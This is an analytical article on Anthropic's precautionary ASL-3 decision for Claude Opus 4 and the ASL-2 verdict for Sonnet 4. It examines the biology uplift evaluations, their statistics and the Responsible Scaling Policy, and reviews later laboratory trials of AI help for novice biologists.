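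Under its old promise, Anthropic would have had to say in advance which Opus 4 results would be a warning of ASL-4. Instead, it ruled out ASL-4 partly on the basis of a creative biology test with no clear threshold and an expert's opinion. Anthropic considered the results reassuring, but outsiders cannot tell which results would have worried it.

One reader of the article asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3. Anthropic may have kept the promise as literally worded. But if a company's duties began only when it confirmed that a model was dangerous, it could postpone them by leaving its tests unfinished. The 2025 policy closes this loophole for safeguards by requiring them even when the danger is uncertain.

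Another reader thought that other companies were far worse, because they neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable steps against them. A third mentioned that the security rules on insiders had recently been weakened. Lovely agreed that this was the more significant retreat.

Lovely complained that a commitment means little if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Perrigo noted that Anthropic judges its own compliance and faces no outside penalty for breaking the policy. The policy does provide for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required reports about Opus 4 without considering whether their conclusions were correct.

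### The case for acting before proof

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes detailed commentary on AI, welcomed the decision. He argued that safeguards should depend on which dangers a company can rule out, and that a model that might need ASL-3 soon needs it now. A company can remove unnecessary safeguards later, but it cannot undo harm that happens before they are in place. He also saw the release as a test of whether Anthropic would look for a technical reason to avoid its own rules, and he thought the company had passed. He was less happy about the weaker security rule and its timing.

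The drawbacks of the safeguards were modest. Outside estimates of the extra computing they required ranged from about 1% to 10%. The classifiers would block some legitimate biological work, but the people doing it could apply for an exemption or use Sonnet 4.

Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to find that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3, and said that this would show the system working as designed. Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a company applies stronger safeguards to every model that it estimates has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If its estimates are accurate, about four in five of those models will turn out not to have needed them, so a company whose safeguards always prove necessary is probably waiting too long to add them.

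However, the company only learns which precautions were unnecessary if it keeps testing. For Opus 4 this would have been difficult, because written tests could no longer show that the model did not need ASL-3, and settling the question would probably have required laboratory trials. Precautions that are easy to adopt may therefore become permanent by default, because ending them is hard.

### What became of the provisional label

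In May 2025 Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and might return the model to ASL-2.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's position on the novice threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Not determined; ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Not determined; ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Not determined; ASL-3 as a precaution |
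| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 because of "demonstrated capabilities" |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as having reached it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as having reached it |

The ASL-3 decisions for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 relied heavily on the unresolved judgement about Opus 4. Anthropic considered Opus 4.1 too small an improvement to require new testing under the policy. It ran some automated tests anyway, but no trials with people and no expert red teaming, and it referred readers to the Claude 4 system card for the reasons behind ASL-3. It then gave Sonnet 4.5 the same protection because that model did better than Opus 4.1 on many tests.

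Anthropic was also still unclear about whether the ASL-3 protections were a choice or an obligation. In one short passage, it wrote both that Sonnet 4.5 "requires deployment under ASL-3 protections" and that using them was "a precautionary, provisional action". Earlier that month, it had acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the biological risk was and whether anyone could estimate it meaningfully.

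For Opus 4.5, Anthropic instead attributed its use of ASL-3 to capabilities the model had demonstrated, and its doubts were now about ASL-4. Critics also turned to the higher thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), agreed that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, but warned that the company's process for such decisions "is breaking down".

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, the company admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. *Section 2*, part of a set of independent notes on Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the new version puts less weight on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall assessments of risk. Opus 4 illustrates why Anthropic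 might want this change, since the company never established whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The novice threshold remains in a narrower form, and Anthropic has since come closer to saying that its models have crossed it. *CB Threat Models*, from the same notes, lists Mythos Preview as having "likely crossed" it. Anthropic wrote that it treats Opus 5 as having the capability, and the Opus 5.5 system card takes the same position on that model. Treating a model as having the capability is close to what the 2025 policy called acting as though it had passed the threshold, and neither phrase amounts to a finding that a novice could succeed with the model's help.

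In the Sonnet 4.5 system card of September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it still had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. That is the last known statement about the model's status, and there is no known announcement of a final finding or a return to ASL-2.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons. If that is right, it is less likely that Opus 4, released a year earlier, would have given decisive help. But limited help might still be "significant" under the policy, and Anthropic may have taken Sonnet 5's safeguards into account.

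Anthropic probably left open whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards because the answer no longer affected its decisions. It had already built the safeguards, its newer models needed them, and showing that Opus 4 did not would have required expensive trials of a model that customers were moving away from. The 2025 policy required the company to review at least once a year whether its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate, but set no deadline for deciding whether a model placed under them as a precaution had needed them.

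## Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic left open whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it "ruled out that Claude Sonnet 4 needs the ASL-3 Standard". The quotation comes from the note at the top of Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

Keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 required more evidence than placing Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 without proving that it had reached the threshold, but had to show that Sonnet 4 was sufficiently far below it. A mistake about Sonnet 4 would also have had worse consequences, because the model came without the new classifiers. Judging by the acquisition trial, someone who switched to Sonnet 4 to avoid the classifiers would still have got almost half the help that Opus 4 gave.

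Sonnet 4 was still trained to avoid harmful answers. When Anthropic sent the models single, plainly harmful requests on many subjects, Sonnet 4 responded harmlessly 98.99% of the time and Opus 4 98.43%. But the classifiers then blocked all of Opus 4's remaining harmful answers on biology, and Sonnet 4 had no such classifiers.

### The results side by side

Most of the figures below come from the Claude 4 system card. Anthropic gave the Virology Capabilities Test scores in later system cards, Opus 4's in the Sonnet 4.5 card and Sonnet 4's in the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (October 2025), which covers a smaller model.

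| Test | Threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial, uplift ratio | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 1.53 (2.1 under the old rubric) | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Acquisition trial, critical failures | None published | In every plan | In every plan | In every plan |
| Expert red teaming | None; experts' judgement | ASL-3 not warranted | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm | Substantially increased risk in parts of the process |
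| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Above, between the other two models | 36% | 41.1% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 18 (17 in the February report) | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Not reached | Close on three parts | Reached on three parts |
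| DNA synthesis screening | Completing the whole task | Not completed | Not completed | Not completed |

The only published threshold that separates Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 is the 0.80 mark on the first virology task. Both models had an acceptable uplift ratio, beat the virology experts, and fell short on the knowledge questions, LAB-Bench and the screening task. Anthropic must therefore have relied on how far apart the scores were, or on the experts' opinions, when it gave the models different safeguards.

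The models were also close in absolute terms on several tests. They tied on the knowledge questions, and everyone who used either model wrote a plan with at least one critical failure. In August, Anthropic reported that it had shown some of the screening scores incorrectly in May, but the correction did not change the outcome.

The LAB-Bench scores that Anthropic later published for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differ by at most 8 points. Sonnet 4 scored higher on laboratory protocols, 74% to 68%, although Anthropic had reported in May that Opus 4 was better than every other model on that part.

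The models differed clearly in the acquisition trial, the virology tasks and the red teaming, which all dealt with long processes rather than separate questions. In the acquisition trial, the group using Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63%. Those scores fall on either side of the 50% threshold that Anthropic had used for the trial in February and then dropped, although Deloitte had changed the rubric since then.

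### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's reasoning depends on comparing Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had placed at ASL-2 three months earlier after trials with novices and three days of red teaming by Deloitte. Anthropic reported then that the red teaming suggested models "do not have capabilities warranting ASL-3 protections". If Sonnet 4 was about as capable in biology as 3.7 Sonnet, ASL-2 should be sufficient for it too.

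There was good evidence that Sonnet 4 was similar to the older model. Their uplift ratios under the same rubric were close, at 1.70 and 1.53, and Deloitte's experts found the models similar. Sonnet 4 improved on the virology tasks, but Anthropic judged that it did so "to a significantly lower degree than Claude Opus 4". It did no better than the older model on some of the shorter tests, and it did worse on the Virology Capabilities Test.

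These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any one result. Chance can distort a small trial, experts may find what they expect, and automated test results depend on the prompts. It is unlikely that all of the methods wrongly placed Sonnet 4 near 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte was involved in several of the tests, which makes their agreement somewhat weaker evidence, but it applied the same standards to Opus 4 and reached a different conclusion.

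Anthropic wrote in the system card that Sonnet 4 had "not improved enough in the relevant capabilities to require the ASL-3 Standard". That compares Sonnet 4 with 3.7 Sonnet, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy compares a model with the online resources of 2023. The two comparisons lead to the same answer only if 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold that Sonnet 4 could improve on it somewhat without reaching the threshold.

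### The virology scores

The virology tasks give the least support for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, because it scored above the rule-out line on both. Anthropic wrote only that it believed the model "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but Anthropic needed evidence that the model was not dangerous, and a score below the rule-in line means only that the test did not establish that it was.

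Scores between the two thresholds call for additional evaluation, and Anthropic presumably counted the acquisition trial and the red teaming as that evaluation, though it does not say so. It had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February despite a score in the same range. Sonnet 4's score on the first task was also the best of five attempts, and a typical attempt may have been below 0.50.

In October, Anthropic split Sonnet 4's scores into their two parts, as it had done for Opus 4 in August.

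| | Sequence design | Laboratory protocols | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, task 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Opus 4, task 1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Sonnet 4, task 2 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Opus 4, task 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 only in sequence design. On the two laboratory protocol tasks, Sonnet 4 matched Opus 4 on the first and did slightly better on the second.

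This supports the different verdicts if design is one of the steps at which most novices would fail, because Opus 4 then removed an obstacle that Sonnet 4 only reduced. If most would fail in the laboratory instead, there is less reason to guard only Opus 4, because the two models gave about equally good written help with laboratory work.

Since May, Sonnet 4's overall score had risen from 0.55 to 0.60 on the first task and fallen from 0.635 to 0.58 on the second. Both scores stayed in the middle zone. Anthropic does not explain either change. The drop may be related to refusals, because in May a helpful-only model had completed the part of the second task that Sonnet 4 refused.

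### The early snapshot

Anthropic described Sonnet 4's uplift figures as initial results and disclosed that participants had used an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable" than the released model. Before release, Anthropic had no score for the final version on the most direct test of help for novices, and that version's uplift may have been higher than 1.70.

Anthropic does not say how early the snapshot was. To match Opus 4, the released model would have had to raise the novices' average by another 21 points, from 42% to 63%. That seems unlikely, because the snapshot had added fewer than 21 points to what people achieved with the internet alone.

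However, Sonnet 4 could have received a different verdict without matching Opus 4. Anthropic's verdict changed at some unknown ratio between 1.70 and 2.53. If that ratio was 2, the snapshot's users would have needed to average 50%, only 8 points more than they scored.

Anthropic compared the final Claude 3.7 Sonnet's automated scores with those of the earlier snapshots, but it reports no such check for Sonnet 4. The released Sonnet 4 scored close to 3.7 Sonnet on the short tests, which is somewhat reassuring. But short tests can miss a difference in uplift, as the tie between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the knowledge questions suggests.

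Some of the gap between the two Claude 4 models may have come from testing an unfinished snapshot of Sonnet 4 against a more finished version of Opus 4, since Anthropic mentions this problem only for Sonnet 4.

### How strong the statistical evidence is

The groups that used the two models averaged 63% ± 13% and 42% ± 11%. The difference is 21 points, with an uncertainty of about 17 points (the square root of the sum of the squared errors). How convincing this difference is depends on what the unexplained ± figures mean.

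If they are standard errors, which measure how far an average is likely to be from its true value, the gap is about 1.2 times its own standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the trial would be weak evidence that Opus 4 helped novices more than Sonnet 4 did.

If the figures are 95% confidence intervals, the gap is 21 ± 17 points, which excludes zero, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. It would be rarer still if the figures are standard deviations, because with groups of 8 to 10 the standard error of the gap would be only 5 or 6 points.

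The ± figures are much more likely to be confidence intervals or standard deviations than standard errors. With 8 to 10 people in a group, a standard error of 13 points implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 37 to 41 points. The control group averaged 25%, and if scores run from 0 to 100%, the largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 45 points. A standard deviation close to that maximum would require nearly everyone to score either zero or full marks. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic treats similar ± figures for the models' refusals as margins of error.

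The gap between the groups was probably not due to chance, although the snapshot and any differences between their members could explain part of it.

The same uncertainty affects Sonnet 4's own result, which matters more for its ASL-2 verdict. If the ± figures are confidence intervals, Sonnet 4 raised scores by 17 points, plus or minus 17, which is barely distinguishable from no help. A rough calculation then puts its true uplift ratio between about 0.9 and 3.0, and the upper end exceeds the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. If the figures are standard deviations, the range stays below 2.8. Without knowing which they are, an outsider cannot tell whether the trial alone was precise enough to clear the snapshot, let alone the released model.

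### "Remained below" or "did not approach"

In May 2025, Anthropic described Sonnet 4's results in two documents, using almost the same sentence in both. It wrote in the system card that the model's improvements "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", and in its report on activating ASL-3 that they "did not approach" those thresholds.

The difference matters because a model just under the threshold has "remained below" it but is not far enough below to qualify for ASL-2. The activation report's wording comes closer to meeting the policy's condition, but the system card's wording fits the results better. Sonnet 4 had passed the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, and on the second virology task it was almost halfway from the rule-out line to the rule-in line. Anthropic wrote that the model was "nearing the human baseline" on three parts of LAB-Bench, where that baseline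 was the threshold.

Anthropic may have meant the overall CBRN-3 threshold in both documents, not the thresholds for individual tests. "Did not approach" would then be a judgement about real-world danger, and the uplift ratio and the red teaming support that judgement. Nothing suggests that the company chose the stronger phrase to mislead, and readers who compared the two documents could see the results.

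### Whether being weaker than Opus 4 is enough

Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objected that this does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities. The objection is sound because Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was above the threshold or, if so, by how much. If Opus 4 was well above it, a somewhat weaker model could be above it too.

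A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post was also puzzled, because they thought current tests were nearly worthless as measures of real ability and that Anthropic should therefore have considered both models dangerous or neither. Poor tests can still show which of two models is stronger, but they are much less useful for finding where the danger begins, which Anthropic needed to know to treat the two models differently.

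The best reply to both objections is that the important comparison was with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not Opus 4. Anthropic had already judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet on separate evidence, and the acquisition trial, the red teaming and most of the short tests showed only small differences between it and Sonnet 4. Anthropic based its verdict on all the evidence together, so no single test had to be decisive.

This reply is persuasive if the verdict on 3.7 Sonnet was right and had some margin. Anthropic believed so, but in February it had also thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3, and Sonnet 4 was one of the two models that came next. Repeated comparisons also carry the "frog-boiling" risk that Anthropic had noted for its creative biology test, in which small increases add up. Sonnet 4's uplift ratio was about 11% higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, and six successive increases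 of that size would take the ratio from 1.53 to almost 2.9, past the acceptable limit.

One step of this kind is a modest risk, and keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was probably reasonable. But "ruled out" is a strong phrase for evidence that was mainly one small trial of an earlier snapshot and the opinion of one firm's experts. No government test of Sonnet 4 is known to have strengthened that evidence.

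### The further testing

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it planned to extend its work on Sonnet 4 "with further analysis and testing". It did not expect the results to change its decision.

No second trial with novices is known to have been published. Anthropic updated the system card in July and September 2025, but the listed changes were a footnote, formatting fixes and corrected figures for a coding test. The biology tests it reported for Opus 4.1 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September were all automated. Anthropic had not promised to publish the further work, so it may have done some of it privately. Four months after Sonnet 4's release, Anthropic put its successor, Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3, which left less reason to test the older model further.

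Sonnet 4's October scores are the closest thing to a published follow-up, but Anthropic published them only to compare the model with Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic kept Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 largely because it scored no higher than Sonnet 4 on most of the ASL-3 biology tests. It ran no trials with people and no expert red teaming for Haiku 4.5.

The comparison was only partly reassuring. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on the first virology task, well above Sonnet 4's 0.60 and close to the rule-in line. It scored only 0.17 on the second task, and Anthropic concluded that it was not reliably good at sequence design. It also scored 32% on the Virology Capabilities Test, lower than Sonnet 4, so it was probably the weaker model overall. But Anthropic was now judging other models' safety against Sonnet 4, and the only published trial of Sonnet 4 with novices had used the early snapshot.

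## Laboratory trials of AI help for novices, 2024 to 2026

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it did not know how much a better written plan would help someone do the laboratory work. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. The largest laboratory trial appeared in February 2026, nine months after the decision. Novices who could use AI models, including Opus 4, were no more likely to complete a demanding series of tasks than novices who had only the internet.

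### The dispute over tacit knowledge

According to Ho and Berg, people who doubt that chatbots could help amateurs build bioweapons raise two main objections. One is that the work depends on somatic tacit knowledge, meaning physical skills that are hard to put into words, which written tests cannot measure. The other is that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which virologists describe as expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". Anthropic's acquisition trial may have covered how to get equipment, but getting it is much harder than planning to get it. However, many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

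Ho and Berg thought both objections had some merit. In June 2025 they concluded that AI companies' tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests showed the danger was plausible and were too limited to rule it out. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. Ho and Berg thought answering the sceptics would probably require laboratory trials.

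Anthropic answered the sceptics in September 2025. It agreed that it would worry less if every novice failed in the laboratory for lack of tacit knowledge. But it argued that a model, unlike a website, can help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, and may pass on know-how that is otherwise hard to find. It also argued that materials had become less of an obstacle, because custom DNA was getting cheaper and standardised kits and common equipment were easy to buy.

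In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio went further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already use in their jobs or studies. But most of those people presumably had a teacher or colleague to correct them, so it takes an experiment to show how well a novice does working alone with a chatbot.

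### Two small pilots

In 2024, Anthropic ran a first experiment in which eight people worked through fairly basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many believe, which is a fair reading for simple procedures. But the high success rate made the experiment nearly useless for measuring uplift, because a model has little room to help people who succeed without it.

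*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a hint of uplift in a group almost as small. The ten participants worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but had no experience of laboratory biology. They had about three days to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a protein. Five participants had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet.

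Three people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one person without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in o1's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three people without o1 had also finished by then, but they describe only one further success in that group, which would make the total two. They also helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what novices can do alone.

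The observations from the sessions are more useful than the scores. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 did not have this problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups: 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 had the internet and any model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were fairly close to the people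 with basic scientific training whom the CBRN-3 threshold concerns.

Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day of the trial, along with Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several OpenAI models, including o3. All ran without safety classifiers. Claude models accounted for about a quarter of the text exchanged between participants and models. Participants could switch models whenever they liked, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of Opus 4 or show whether it helped more than Sonnet 4.

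Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, they had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and use cells to produce a harmless virus. These three core tasks model the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure of success was completing all three. In a fifth task, they measured the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers set goals but provided no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

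Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for each task. In the table below, a ratio above 1 favours the group with AI models.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
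| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI models and five without. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

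There were still signs of modest help. The group with AI models mastered cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. This result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. If AI had no effect, five independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time.

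The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people with AI models than without reached the step. These 21 results are weaker evidence than independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

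### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. The tasks turned out to be much harder, which left too few successes for a sensitive comparison. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

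The interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62, a rough upper limit just below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable in its acquisition trial. Anthropic originally derived that ratio for a real-world trial that would include practical skill, so it applies more naturally to this result than to a score on a written plan. But one more success in the group with AI models would have moved the upper end of the interval to about 3.1, above 2.8.

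The methods give little reason to suspect bias. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the target for virus production because they had supplied too little DNA for the original one, but they did not yet know who was in which group.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include AI companies, funded the trial along with two foundations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Anthropic had said in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Forum with Sentinel Bio. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also helped design and run the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say that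 funders had no authority over the design. Companies were therefore involved in testing their own models, but it would have been hard for them to influence blinded measurements.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The results surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of people with only the internet and 27% of those with AI models would complete the core tasks. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices the most, expecting 30% and 40%.

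This suggests that laboratory work is a higher barrier than many virologists thought, but the cell culture results suggest the opposite. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize unhealthy cells, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI models completed the task. Hong and colleagues describe this as much better than expected, although they had assumed a 53% success rate when planning the trial.

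In a November 2026 analysis from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans attribute the lack of uplift partly to the models. They re-examined the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them before starting the bench work. Participants could make these choices entirely on a computer, so manual skill did not matter at that stage.

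Sixty people with AI models requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But the laboratory notebooks showed that many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, only 29 made a final attempt with pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of the 60 succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 recorded as requesting the right materials and 41% of the 29 whose final attempt could have worked.

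If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the analysis shows that tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding participants back. The group without the models succeeded about as often as the group with them, so the analysis does not show that the models made people worse at the task.

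The novices got bad advice even though Opus 4 had come close to a perfect score for sequence design on one virology task in Anthropic's own tests. In that test, however, the model had specialised software and prompts that Anthropic had refined, and only the best of five attempts counted. The novices wrote their own prompts, often to other models, and could not easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

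Some participants may also have used the models poorly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% never uploaded an image, not counting images sent to Claude, which the researchers could not track. A photograph could help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

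Models helped novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without biology training answered questions and completed computer tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, but they did worse than the models alone. So novices can fail to use a model's full ability even when a task involves no laboratory work.

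Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. They think a new trial could find more uplift. The forecasters expected less from newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. No repeat with 2026 models is known to have been published.

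### What a null result means for the Opus 4 decision

Anthropic could not have used these results in May 2025, because the trial began a month after it released Opus 4. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), argues that results from such trials will usually come too late for a model's release. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of LAB-Bench, but took four people more than a year. The author suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run on each model.

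If the results had been available, they would have strengthened the case for keeping Opus 4 at ASL-2, because they make a very large effect on novices' laboratory skills unlikely, at least for people with eight weeks to learn. They would not have been conclusive, because a near doubling was still possible and Anthropic's policy does not quantify the "significant" help that requires ASL-3. Most forecasters also treated the results as relevant but not decisive. Of the 65 whom Parry and colleagues surveyed again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

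The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others, as Ho and Berg had predicted of laboratory studies. Participants got a working laboratory and all the materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through the whole process. The virus was also easier to make than many others. But participants had only 156 hours and could not study at home, while the attackers described in Anthropic's policy have up to a year and presumably more motivation. As in the acquisition trial, it is unclear how more time would change the ratio between the groups.

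The laboratory results also do not contradict the acquisition trial, in which novices with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without it. That trial measured planning, which includes stages that Hong and colleagues left out, such as obtaining materials. A model could help greatly with making a plan but only slightly with carrying it out. Someone who wanted a weapon would have to do both, and the harder part would limit their chance of success.

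Anthropic had defended its 2.8 threshold on the assumption that models help people less in practice than on paper. The laboratory evidence supports that assumption, with a best estimate of about 1.4 for a typical task, but the two figures measure different things and the laboratory group used a mixture of models. Small advantages on each task also showed no sign of compounding into a large one across the whole sequence, although nine successes are too few to rule this out.

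The METR author favours preparing safeguards early, without waiting for a trial to find uplift, as Anthropic did before Opus 4. This is partly because it gives a company time to reduce the number of harmless questions the safeguards block. Anthropic can tighten or relax the safeguards on Opus 4 when new results arrive because the model runs on servers the company controls, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back.
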